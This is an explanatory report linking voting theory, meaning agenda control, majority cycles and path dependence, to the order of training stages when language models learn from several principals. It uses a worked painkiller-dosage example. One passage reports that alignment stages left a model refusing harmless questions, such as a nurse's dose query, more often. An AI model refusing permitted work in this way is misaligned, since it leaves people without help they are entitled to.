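# Order effects and agenda control when AI systems learn from many principals in sequence

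## How one model comes to learn from many principals in turn

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Developers set these parameters by training the model in several stages, and different people shape different stages. They include people who write books and web pages, annotators who compare answers, and the company or institute that builds the model. After training, businesses that build products on the model and people who use those products add their own instructions.

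A *principal* is a person or body whose preferences or instructions the developer intends the model to learn or follow. A *stage* is one block of training on one source of data or preferences, and each stage begins from the model that the previous one produced. The principals therefore take turns, which raises the questions of whether the order alone changes what the model ends up doing and, if it does, whether whoever sets the order controls the result. Voting theorists have long asked the same questions about committees, where the *agenda* is the order in which alternatives come to a vote and the *agenda setter* is whoever chooses it. By analogy, whoever orders the training stages is an agenda setter. Little published work connects the two subjects directly, so we mostly have to infer how far the analogy holds.

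Suppose people ask a model how much of a common painkiller they can take in a day. The developer's safety team wants the model to give no figure and refer the person to a doctor or pharmacist (the referral). A pharmacy chain that runs the model in its app wants the dose from the packet and an invitation to talk to one of its pharmacists (the packet answer). The user, a nurse, wants the maximum dose, the conditions that lower it and the early signs of overdose (the full answer). No single reply satisfies all three principals, who reach the model at different times and by different routes.

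### Training, stage by stage

All the training stages rest on one operation, the gradient step. The developer picks a measure of error, the *loss*. For each parameter, calculus tells how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way downhill:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The gradient depends on the current parameters, so the same training example can move a model in different directions early and late in training. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the usual training stages as one optimisation problem that developers solve repeatedly, each time with a different loss and different data.

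Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, code repositories, web pages and archives (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). The people who wrote this text are principals only in a weak sense. The model learns to imitate them, but hardly any of them meant to instruct it, and the developer decides whose text to include. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, which makes them a useful example. Their pretraining began with 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The team honoured website owners' opt-outs, even for copies of pages made before the opt-out, so owners could withhold their own pages but had no say in what else was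 included. After pretraining, a model has seen packet leaflets, textbooks and forum threads about painkillers, and can give any of the three answers depending on how the question starts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. The preferences come from whoever writes the answers, which is often another model. The text part of the Apertus 1.5 mixture has about 3.7 million examples, including 13,765 conversations about safety. The Apertus team found that some of these conversations refused harmless questions and some gave harmful answers, so it had an open model from OpenAI rewrite the replies and a second model check them. The resulting idea of proper caution comes partly from OpenAI and partly from the Swiss engineers who picked its model. The share of examples that come from users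 varies a lot between developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in which 302,406 of roughly 2.1 million fine-tuning examples come from WildChat, a collection of real people's chatbot conversations.

Preference training works from comparisons. In the classic form, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out, people see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. The developer then trains a second network, the *reward model*, to score answers so that its scores predict those picks. Last, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. If training pursued the score alone, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score highly, so developers add a penalty. In the version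 that Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. π_ref is the same probability under the *reference model*, the model from which preference training penalises departures. It is usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood when the stage began. β sets how heavy the penalty is. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) has the same aim but needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of preferred and rejected answers and raises the probability of the preferred one against the rejected one, measuring both relative to the reference model.

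Reinforcement learning can also use rewards from a program that checks the model's answers, such as whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Xu and colleagues used 349,300 prompts of this kind. No person judges each answer, though someone chose the prompts and wrote the checks. A program can't check the answer to a question about painkillers in this way, so this stage affects how the model answers it only indirectly.

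### What becomes of disagreement

To *aggregate* preferences is to combine those of many people into one collective choice or ranking. Preference training does this whether or not anyone planned it. Suppose 100 annotators compare the referral with the full answer, and 60 pick the referral. The standard reward model then scores the referral higher by ln(60/40), about 0.41. At the optimum of the formula above, the trained model's odds of giving the referral rather than the full answer are e^(0.41/β) times the reference model's. With β = 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues used in one of their preference stages, the factor is about 58. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the trained model would give the referral 98% of the time, although only 60% of the annotators preferred it.

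The reference model matters as much as the annotators here. If an earlier stage had left the full answer a hundred times likelier than the referral, the same 100 annotators would leave it still ahead, by about 100 to 58. (Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.)

Conitzer and colleagues describe learning from diverse annotators as "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation", and they show that the choice of aggregation rule can change the outcome. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three standard voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots.

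Often the annotators are not people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs match an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model and count the large model's answer as preferred. The principal behind such a pair is the developer, who adopted the rule. AI judges also have biases that nobody chose. Song reviews evidence that they favour longer answers, answers from their own model family and whichever answer comes first.

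The last training stage of Apertus 1.5, the charter stage, adds another set of principals. The team had drafted a charter of values, and *Apertus* (2025) reports a survey in which 163 Swiss residents mostly agreed with the charter's articles. In this stage, a judge model reads an answer alongside the charter and writes feedback, and training moves Apertus towards the answer it would give if it could see that feedback. The team also scored agreement with the charter after every training stage, and the scores for the eight-billion-parameter version were as follows.

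| Stage, in order | Source of the training signal | Charter score afterwards (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers, many by other models | 33.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Automatic checks of maths, code and format | 34.3 |
| DPO | An AI judge of helpfulness | 56.8 |
| Charter stage | An AI judge's feedback under the charter | 66.7 |

The biggest gain came from DPO, where the judge scored only helpfulness, so a principal's influence can't be inferred from the name of a stage. The two alignment stages also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, plausibly including a nurse's question about maximum doses.

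### Instructions after training

Once training stops, the remaining principals act through text. The pharmacy chain writes a *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and the developer may add one too. The nurse's messages come after it. This text affects the output without changing any parameters, because the model computes its probabilities from all the text it is given. System prompts can also change quickly, as Lawfare notes, while a training stage takes hours or weeks to redo.

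Some AI developers publish rules for conflicts at this point. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command from OpenAI through developers (its word for business customers) to users. Developers and users can't override a small set of hard rules, but they can override a larger set of defaults. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out similar rules for Anthropic's models. It uses "principals" more narrowly than this report does, to mean Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the users. It also lists poor answers to medical questions "out of excessive caution" among the failures Anthropic would dislike, so an AI developer as a whole may not want what its safety team wants.

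The constitution also reaches the model earlier, during training. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the constitution's principles at that stage to criticise and revise its own answers. Exactly how the constitution enters training is harder to find out, and Shany complains about this gap in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

### Who decides the sequence

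In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify the points in an AI system's development where several parties have a legitimate stake in a decision. These decisions range from whether to build the system, through its data, labels, architecture, training objectives and fine-tuning, to whether to release it and which sources and principles steer it in use. They object that a few people make most of these decisions centrally, and they propose voting methods for each point. For example, stakeholders could choose the principles of a constitution the way voters elect a committee.

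The order of the training stages is not a separate item on their list, and their basic formal model does not include it. That model treats the finished system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y that takes all the preferences at once, where X is the user's input, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the output. Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of the n stakeholders because the developer decides what f is. In a staged pipeline, that decision includes choosing whose preferences the system is trained on first.

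Developers' engineers choose the order, mostly for engineering reasons. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) comes before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly places preference training after SFT because it refines the ranking among behaviours the model can already produce. The order of later stages varies. Olmo 3's recipe puts DPO, a form of preference training, before reinforcement learning, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the shorter answers DPO produces can help the later stage. Apertus 1.5's recipe puts reinforcement learning before DPO. These arguments concern what a model can learn and don't address whose preferences should prevail.

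A principal can also lose its turn because of an engineering problem. Xu and colleagues left the charter stage out of their larger, 70-billion-parameter model because mathematics scores fell in trials. After the release, they traced the fall to two training runs that had been configured to split text into tokens differently.

### What counts as order dependence

*Order dependence* is a difference in outcome caused only by changing the order of the same inputs in the same amounts. *Path independence* means that every order of the same inputs gives the same outcome. A(θ) is the model that results from training θ on the safety team's data, and B(θ) is the model that results from training θ on the pharmacy chain's data. The two updates *commute* if B(A(θ)) = A(B(θ)). The outcome the principals care about is the model's behaviour, here how often it gives the referral, the packet answer or the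 full answer.

"Same amounts" covers the training settings as well as the number of examples. In the smaller Apertus model, DPO ran for 948 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, and the charter stage ran for 117 steps at a rate fifty times lower. A fair swap would have to move each stage together with its settings. "Same inputs" means the prompts, the judge and the charter, which the principals and the developer supply. It can't include the answers that the judge assesses, because the model writes them in both stages and they change when the stages are swapped. Two runs in the same order can also differ by chance, so a difference between orders counts as an order effect only if it is larger than the difference between such runs.

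By this standard, the table above does not test order, because it follows a single sequence. Xu and colleagues did try leaving a stage out. On a test of instruction following, DPO straight after SFT scored 86.1, reinforcement learning alone 85.8, and reinforcement learning followed by DPO 89.6. But they report no run of DPO followed by reinforcement learning, which would show whether order matters. Olmo 3 uses that order, but with a different base model and different data, so comparing the two model families would not settle the question either.

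The effect of data quantity is easy to confuse with order dependence. If the pharmacy chain supplies ten times as many examples as the safety team, and the model gives the packet answer whichever set it learns from first, the cause is the number of examples rather than their order.

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability during later training. After supervised fine-tuning on texts of up to 16,384 tokens, the smaller Apertus model's score on a test of retrieval from very long texts dropped from 54.8 to 8.3, and the team added a stage to repair it. *ACLArena* (2026) reports a training method that raised a search score from 25.0 to 38.0 but lowered an instruction-following score from 84.8 to 53.6. Forgetting is a change within one training sequence, while order dependence is a difference between the results of two sequences. Forgetting often produces order dependence, but not if both orders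 erase the same skill equally.

The third is a curriculum, an order that a developer picks because the model learns better that way. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model to imitate a larger one on the small model's own attempts at maths problems, then measured its average accuracy on six maths tests and one science test. A short round of SFT beforehand raised the best accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%. A model that had first reached 38.5% through reinforcement learning fell to 28.4% under the same imitation training. The order of stages matters here, but everyone involved wants correct answers, so a better curriculum leaves no principal worse off. With the painkiller question, an order that favours the referral leaves the nurse worse off.

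Order dependence between principals can arise in three ways. First, a group's majority preferences can be circular, favoring X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so the winner of a series of votes depends on which options are compared first. Second, training updates can fail to commute, because each stage computes its gradients from the parameters the previous stage produced. Third, a model can give uneven weight to different positions in its input, so that an instruction counts for more at the start of a conversation, for example, than in the middle. Any one of these can occur without the others. If the referral and the full answer were the only options, majority preferences could not be circular, but training on the safety team's data last might still produce a different model from training on it first.

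## Majority cycles and the order of votes

Suppose the three principals in the painkiller example sat on a committee and settled the question by majority vote. Call the referral X, the packet answer Y and the full answer Z. The members rank them like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (safety team) | X | Y | Z |
| 2 (pharmacy chain) | Y | Z | X |
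| 3 (nurse) | Z | X | Y |

(The nurse puts the packet answer last because it doubles as an advertisement for the pharmacy.)

Voters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, so X beats Y by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, so Y beats Z. Voters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X, so Z beats X. This circular pattern is a *majority cycle*. Every member has a perfectly orderly ranking, but the committee as a whole has none. It also lacks a *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. (The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied voting in eighteenth-century France.)

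The committee could still reach a decision by voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third. Assume that voting is *sincere*, meaning that members vote for the option they prefer at each step. If X meets Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If Y meets Z first, Y wins and then loses to X. If Z meets X first, Z wins and then loses to Y. The last option to enter always wins because the only option that could beat it has already been eliminated. A chair who wants the full answer can therefore get it by scheduling it last. The members' rankings are the same under all three agendas, so this is order dependence in the strict sense.

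The committee can also choose an option that every member ranks below another. For example, it might add an option W, the full answer followed by a page of boilerplate, which every member ranks just below Z. The committee first votes between Z and Y, then between the winner and X, and finally between that winner and W. Y beats Z with the votes of 1 and 2, and X beats Y with the votes of 1 and 3. Then W beats X, because voters 2 and 3 both rank Z and W above X. The committee ends with W, although all three members prefer Z, which they eliminated in the first vote.

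### Voters who look ahead

*Sophisticated* voters vote with the final result in view. If they know one another's rankings, they can reason backwards from the last vote, where everyone votes for what they prefer because no later votes remain. Under the agenda "X against Y, winner against Z", Z would beat X in the last vote, but Y would beat Z. If X wins the first vote, the final result will therefore be Z. Voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, so both vote for Y in the first vote, and Y goes on to win. The safety team gains by voting against its favourite, because sincere voting would have led to Z, its last choice.

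Foresight also keeps the committee from choosing W. Under the agenda that led to W, members can see that if X advances, W will win the last vote. A majority therefore votes against X, and Y wins.

The agenda setter still controls the three-option cycle, though. With sophisticated voters, the option that beats the last entrant wins, so a setter who wants Z schedules X last instead of Z. The setter now needs to know how the members will vote.

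How much voters' foresight weakens the agenda setter depends on which agendas the rules allow. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, find that when every type of agenda common in parliamentary practice is allowed, the agenda has more influence over strategic voters than the standard view of the time held. On that view, a setter facing sincere voters is close to a dictator and a setter facing strategic voters is much weaker. But it assumes one type of agenda, the kind used in the examples above, while real legislatures and committees often use others. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, go further by letting the setter make each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, instead of fixing a list in advance. Their setter gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever policy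 the voters start from, provided that preferences meet a condition called manipulability.

### Amendment and successive procedures

Parliaments mostly use one of two procedures for voting on a list of options, both defined in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015). Under the *amendment procedure*, which the committee has been using, members vote between the first two options on the agenda, then between the winner and the third, and so on to the end. The US Congress and the parliaments of the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland use it. Most other Western European parliaments use the *successive procedure*, in which members first vote on whether to accept the first option outright. If a majority prefers it to everything still to come, it wins and voting stops. Otherwise it drops out and members vote on the next.

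A newer rule comes from Horan and Sprumont, and Yang (2023), in *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule*, analyses it. It first shortlists every option that loses to nothing earlier on the agenda, then picks whichever shortlisted option comes last. Here is what the three rules do with the cycle when everyone votes sincerely:

| Agenda | Amendment | Successive | Two-stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
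| X, Y, Z | Z | Y | X |
| Y, Z, X | X | Z | Y |
| Z, X, Y | Y | X | Z |

In each row, the same ballots in the same order produce three different winners under different rules, so the effect of order depends on the rule. A late place on the agenda helps an option under the amendment procedure, while the first option on each of these agendas wins under the two-stage rule.

A Condorcet winner limits the effect of voting order, but how much depends on the procedure. Suppose the nurse now dislikes the referral most and ranks Z, then Y, then X. The packet answer Y becomes a Condorcet winner, because voters 2 and 3 prefer it to X and voters 1 and 2 prefer it to Z. Under the amendment procedure, Y wins from any position on the agenda because it wins every vote it enters. The first position is the hardest, since an option there has to beat all the others in turn. Yang observes that an option placed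 first wins only if it is the Condorcet winner.

Under the successive procedure, Y can lose. If the agenda is Y, X, Z, the committee first votes on whether to accept Y. Only voter 2 ranks Y above both rivals, so Y is rejected, and Z then beats X. Bredereck and colleagues point out that sincere voting guarantees that a Condorcet winner wins under this procedure only if it comes in one of the last two places. No earlier option can win, because it would need a majority that prefers it to everything after it, including the Condorcet winner. But the Condorcet winner also needs a single majority that ranks it above all the remaining options. Its pairwise majority is enough when one rival remains, but when two or more remain, different voters may make up its majorities against each of them.

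So order can matter without any cycle. Lehtinen, a political theorist at the University of Helsinki, makes the same point against a common assumption that path dependence and cycles go together. A Condorcet winner does make amendment agendas path-independent if voters are sincere, or if they are strategic and have complete information. The strategic case follows from the same backward reasoning as before. A vote to keep the Condorcet winner leads to its being chosen, and no majority prefers the outcome of any other vote.

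### How hard it is to find a winning agenda

With three options, a setter can try every order by hand. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but that doesn't protect the voters. Bredereck and colleagues prove that a setter who knows every sincere voter's ranking can quickly find an agenda that elects a chosen option, or learn that none exists. For n voters and m options, the number of steps grows like n·m² under the successive procedure and n·m² + m³ under the amendment procedure. With a thousand voters and twenty options, either procedure takes roughly 400,000 steps, which a computer can easily do.

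The setter can build the agenda without searching through the orders. Under the amendment procedure, an option can win on some agenda exactly when it belongs to the *top cycle*, the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside the group. Political scientists have known this since Nicholas Miller's work, and Bredereck and colleagues add a way to construct the agenda. Any member of the top cycle has a chain of majority victories to every other option. In the four-option example, W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats Z, so W belongs to the top cycle. Reversing that chain gives the agenda Z, Y, X, W, under which W wins.

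Under the successive procedure, the setter builds the agenda from the back. To elect X in the original cycle, the setter puts X last and Y just before it, since X beats Y. Z would beat X head to head, but only the nurse ranks Z above both X and Y, so Z loses when it is put first. The order Z, Y, X therefore elects X. With more options, the setter can keep adding to the front, even options that would beat the favourite head to head, as long as no majority prefers the added option to everything behind it.

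The setter's problem becomes hard when the setter knows only part of the voters' rankings. Deciding which options could possibly win is then NP-hard under both procedures, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This gives little protection to a small committee choosing among few options, because the difficulty comes from the number of options, and the problem is tractable when that number is fixed. Yang also finds that, under the two-stage rule, agenda control is easy with full information and the possible-winner question is hard without it.

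A fast algorithm for finding a successful agenda does not guarantee that one exists. Bredereck and colleagues ran their algorithms on rankings from real elections and found that successful agenda control was very rare. Adding strategic voters could change the result, but on average it took a coalition of more than half the voters.

### A flying club and the laboratory

The best-known attempt to control a real group by its agenda began in a large flying club. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting how many aircraft to keep and of what kinds. Preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but the members still disagreed strongly. Two of them, Michael Levine and Charles Plott, had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978),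 they conclude that, under some conditions, whoever sets the agenda can determine what a group decides without any other power over it. They add that nobody yet knows how widely those conditions hold.

An agenda in their sense includes the way the options are grouped. A club can decide first on the number of aircraft and then on the types, or the other way round, and each vote removes a block of fleets. It's less clear what sincere voting means here, because a member whose favourite fleet has seven aircraft, but who dislikes every other fleet of seven, could honestly vote for or against seven. An agenda setter who wants to predict the result therefore needs a theory of how people choose between blocks as well as their rankings.

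The earlier working paper, Levine and Plott (1975), *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, offers such a theory as a mathematical model and uses the club and several series of laboratory experiments to support it. It claims that the agenda is a major influence on what a group chooses, that the influence is regular enough to model, and that this has practical importance. The experiments matter because a club that meets once can't show what the same members would have chosen under another agenda, while a laboratory can give new groups the same preferences and change only the agenda.

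This kind of agenda influence depends heavily on how far ahead people look. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) ran committees on a fixed agenda of two-way votes, where a setter who knew whether members were myopic or strategic could control the result. Their subjects began by voting myopically and became more strategic with experience. Repeating the same preferences over several meetings encouraged strategic voting more than publicly announcing how many voters held each set of preferences. This suggests that people learn to vote strategically by seeing where their earlier votes led, which a group that meets only once, as the flying club did, cannot do. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* also reports laboratory findings that conflict with the claim that sophisticated voting is everywhere.

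Palfrey (2014), however, takes the results of some committee experiments to suggest that members weren't simply myopic. In these experiments, described in his survey *Experiments in Political Economy*, every member paid a fee whenever a proposal passed. Some voters may have rejected changes that would have made them better off immediately because they feared further changes and fees. *Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a class exercise in which students vote on which public projects to fund. Different agendas produce a cycle and inefficiently high spending, and the students then work out for themselves how agendas and strategic voting change the result.

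Evidence from legislatures is harder to interpret. Bredereck and colleagues cite one study that found sophisticated voting in the US Congress and another that found successful insincere voting to be very rare in the Norwegian parliament, which uses the successive procedure. Voting records may not be able to show whether members look ahead. Austen-Smith (1987) shows in *Sophisticated Sincerity* that under the amendment procedure with complete information, sophisticated voters cast the same votes as sincere ones when the agenda results from members' strategic choices. Members act strategically when they decide what to propose, so apparently sincere votes are not evidence that nobody looked ahead.

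### Plott's path independence condition

Plott also gave a general test for whether a method of choosing depends on the route. Let C(S) stand for what a group chooses from a set of options S. Divide the options into two heaps, A and B, in any way you like. Choose from each heap, then choose from the winners. Plott's condition requires this to give the same result as choosing from everything at once:

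C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

Pairwise majority voting fails the test when there is a cycle, such as when X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. If X and Y are in one heap and Z is in the other, X wins its heap and then loses to Z. If Y and Z are in one heap and X is in the other, Y wins its heap and then loses to X. The condition requires both results to equal C({X, Y, Z}), which is impossible because the results differ.

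A group with a *transitive* preference does not have this problem. Transitivity means that if the group prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. If the group ranks the options transitively and without ties, and always chooses the highest-ranked option available, its top option wins in whichever heap it is placed and then wins the final choice.

For rules that always pick exactly one winner, the converse holds too. Suppose such a rule satisfies the condition and picks x from a large set, and let S be any smaller subset that contains x. The overall winner must be either the winner from S or the winner from the rest, and x isn't in the rest, so the rule must pick x from S. Now suppose the rule picks x over y and y over z. It can't pick y from all three, because it would then have to pick y over x, and it can't pick z, because it would then have to pick z over y. It therefore picks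 x from all three, and so picks x over z, which makes the pairwise choices transitive.

Rules that may keep several options are less constrained. For example, one rule removes an option only if everyone prefers some other available option to it. From X, Y, Z and W it removes only W, because everyone prefers Z. This rule satisfies Plott's condition, but its choices don't follow from any transitive ranking with ties. The group ranks Z above W but doesn't rank Z against X, or X against W, because its members disagree about both pairs. Path independence is easy to achieve here because the rule leaves the disagreement among X, Y and Z unresolved. If someone then has to pick one of the three, the order can matter again.

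### Decisions that bind later ones

In the examples so far, only one option could win. Groups also decide series of linked questions, in which an early answer limits the later ones. A government that first commits to low taxes may have to reject spending that it would have approved if the spending had come up first. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002, published in a journal in 2004) gives a formal model of such cases.

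In the model, an individual or a group has an initial view on each proposition and considers the propositions one at a time. If its earlier decisions imply an answer to the next proposition, it adopts that answer, whatever its initial view. Otherwise it follows its initial view. List calls this the *priority-to-the-past* rule, and courts that follow precedent work roughly this way.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke its terms, and whether the defendant is liable, which is true if and only if the first two are. The first judge thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. The third thinks the defendant broke the terms but the contract was invalid. Majorities therefore think that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke its terms, and that the defendant isn't liable. If the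 court votes on the two conditions first, it has to find the defendant liable. If it votes on liability first, it finds the defendant not liable. When it then accepts that the contract was valid, it must also hold that the defendant kept to the terms, although two of the three judges disagree.

List calls path dependence *strong* when two orders give contradictory verdicts, as here. It is *weak* when the outcomes differ without contradiction. For example, someone who accepts two claims but has never drawn the obvious conclusion from them will accept the conclusion if it comes up last but may pass over it if it comes up first. List proves that path dependence is strong exactly when the initial views are jointly inconsistent, and weak exactly when they are consistent but leave out something they imply.

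A group can have both problems even when all its members are perfectly rational and so have neither themselves. List's second result is that a group can't rule out path dependence if its procedure has to handle every combination of rational individual views, treat all members alike and reach a verdict on every proposition. The ways out he discusses include letting one member decide and assuming that the combinations of views that cause path dependence won't occur.

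Fixing the order in advance doesn't remove the problem either. When the court votes on the conditions first, the second judge can foresee a finding of liability that this judge thinks is wrong. The judge can prevent it by voting, untruthfully, that the contract was invalid. List's third result is that path dependence allows manipulation both by whoever sets the order and by members who misstate their views.

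An early place in the order helps under priority to the past, whereas a late place helped under the amendment procedure with sincere voters. List also mentions an opposite rule, priority to the present, under which the group accepts its view on the new proposition and revises earlier decisions to fit. The same initial views and order of questions could then lead to a different verdict. Gold and List (2004) apply the model to individuals in *Framing as Path Dependence*, using it to explain why people's choices depend on how a problem is presented. An agenda can therefore influence even a single decision maker with inconsistent views.

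### How common cycles are

Random rankings of three options rarely produce a cycle. If each of three voters picks one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations form a cycle, or about 5.6%. The figure approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows, and it rises with more options. But real voters don't rank options at random, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether real preferences produce more or fewer cycles than random rankings would.

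William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that the results on cycles leave the idea of a popular will empty, because a vote whose outcome depends on the procedure can't reveal what the people want. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that such situations rarely arise in real politics. In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013), Ingham also rejects Riker's conclusion but thinks Mackie greatly overstates the case.

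If the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options nearer their own ideal, a Condorcet winner exists at the median voter's ideal point. The painkiller answers could form such a line, from least information to most: referral, packet answer, full answer. The original cycle depended on the nurse ranking the middle option last. Once the nurse ranked the answers Z, Y, X, every ranking fitted the line and the packet answer became a Condorcet winner.

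With two or more dimensions, the same taste for compromise has nearly the opposite effect. Ingham's example is an assembly that divides a budget among three categories. Each member has an ideal division and likes proposals better as they move in a straight line towards it. In that setting Condorcet winners almost never exist, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change in preferences is enough to destroy one. The reason is easy to see when three people divide a dollar. Whatever the split, two of them can gain by taking money from the third. (For decisions in several dimensions, Richard McKelvey proved that a series of majority votes can lead almost anywhere.)

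Mackie argues that experiments refute these theorems' predictions, because laboratory committees settle on an outcome instead of cycling. Palfrey describes the study that began this line of work, in which Fiorina and Plott ran 65 committees of five. Members proposed points on a two-dimensional grid, voted each proposal up or down against the current point, and earned money according to where the committee stopped. Some committees had preferences with a Condorcet winner. In others, the experimenters had moved one member's ideal point slightly so that there was no Condorcet winner. The outcomes clustered in both cases.

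Ingham replies that Mackie confuses a cycle in people's preferences with a cycle of decisions, in which a group adopts X, then Z, then Y, then X again. The theorems are about cycles in preferences. A committee can have cyclic preferences and still stop voting, and the committees in question had such preferences by design. No one controlled the agenda in Fiorina and Plott's committees, so their stability is weak evidence of what an agenda setter could have done with the same members.

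The real-election results from Bredereck and colleagues partly support Mackie. Under the amendment procedure, with sincere voters and no ties, an agenda setter can change the winner only if there is no Condorcet winner. If successful control is very rare, most of those elections probably had a Condorcet winner. But those elections had a fixed list of options, which people can rank in full. A budget can be divided in endless ways, so nobody can run the same check on it, and Ingham's argument is stronger there. Chatbot answers also differ in several ways at once, such as length, caution and tone, but whether people's judgments of them form cycles is a separate empirical question.

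## How far an agenda setter can move a majority

The agenda setters in the last section mostly reordered a fixed list of options. A setter who can also write the options has more power, and how much more depends on how many ways the options can differ.

Suppose the options differ in only one way, such as how much a three-member town council adds to next year's roads budget. Member A wants to add nothing, member C wants 3 million and member B wants 6 million, and each prefers amounts closer to their own. The median ideal, 3 million, wins a majority vote against any other amount, because A and C prefer it to anything higher and B and C prefer it to anything lower. Duncan Black's median voter theorem gives the same result for any odd number of voters who like an option less the further it is from their ideal in either direction.

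Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that if voters care only about how far an amount is from the one they prefer, one amount beats another exactly when it is closer to the median voter's preference. Suppose the median voter prefers an extra 3 million, the default is an extra 5 million, and the setter wants zero. She can win by proposing slightly more than 1 million, but no series of votes can take the council further from 3 million than it started.

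### Two budgets at once

If the council also sets the schools budget, each policy is a point (x, y), where x is the extra money for roads and y is the extra money for schools, in millions. A's ideal is (0, 0), B's is (6, 0) and C's is (3, 5). Everyone prefers policies that are closer to their ideal in straight-line distance. Political scientists call these Euclidean preferences.

A policy loses if a line can be drawn through it with a majority of ideal points on one side, because all of those voters prefer a policy a small step straight towards their side. An unbeaten policy therefore needs voters balanced around it in every direction. On a single issue, the median is balanced in the only direction there is to check, but a plane has infinitely many directions. Plott proved in 1967 that if no two of an odd number of voters share an ideal point, an unbeaten policy has to be one voter's ideal,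 and the other voters have to pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. The council would satisfy this condition if C's ideal point were (3, 0), halfway between A and B. With C at (3, 5), every policy loses to some other policy.

A setter can exploit this. Suppose the council starts at (3, 2) and she wants to move it to (8.6, 8.6), a much higher level of spending that no member wants. She proposes three changes in turn, and the members vote sincerely. The table gives each policy's distance from each member's ideal.

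| Policy | From A | From B | From C | Who prefers it to the policy before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 2) | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.00 | (start) |
| (3, −1.9) | 3.55 | 3.55 | 6.90 | A and B |
| (−3, 1.7) | 3.45 | 9.16 | 6.85 | A and C |
| (8.6, 8.6) | 12.16 | 8.98 | 6.66 | B and C |

Each of the three proposals passes by two votes to one, and each member is on the winning side twice. Yet the final outcome is further from every member's ideal than the starting point was, so all three would vote to go back.

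Each proposal moves the current point almost to its reflection in the line through two of A, B and C. The reflection of (3, 2) in the line through A and B is (3, −2), which is the same distance from A and from B as (3, 2) is. A point slightly short of the reflection, such as (3, −1.9), is a little better for both of them and much worse for C. The next proposal uses the line through A and C, and the last uses the line through B and C. In each move, the majority gains between 0.05 and 0.2, while the third member loses between 3.9 and 8.7.

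### The theorems of McKelvey and Schofield

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that the council is typical. Suppose policies vary in two or more dimensions, voters have Euclidean preferences, and every policy loses to some other by majority vote. Then a finite chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. A setter who knows the voters' ideal policies can therefore lead them from any starting point to her own ideal, provided they vote sincerely.

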